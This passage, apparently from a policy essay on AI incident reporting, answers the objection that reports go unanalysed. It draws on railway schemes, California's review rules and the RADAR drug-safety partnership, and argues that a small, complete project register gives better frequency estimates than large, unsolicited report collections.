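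The hardest objection to answer is that reports are useless if nobody analyses them. Some railway companies left their reporting scheme because they thought it achieved nothing. Wei and Heim observe that AI has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. Gailmard and colleagues point to RADAR, a partnership founded in 1998 in which academics investigate drug cases themselves. It found harms from cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and ordinary reporting had missed, and led to changes in drug labels.

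A small, complete dataset is better for estimating frequency than a large, incomplete one. One analyst could review the final reports of a 50-project register in a few days and publish a rate with its uncertainty interval. An office would need far longer to review thousands of unsolicited reports, and it would still have to guess how many runs were uneventful.
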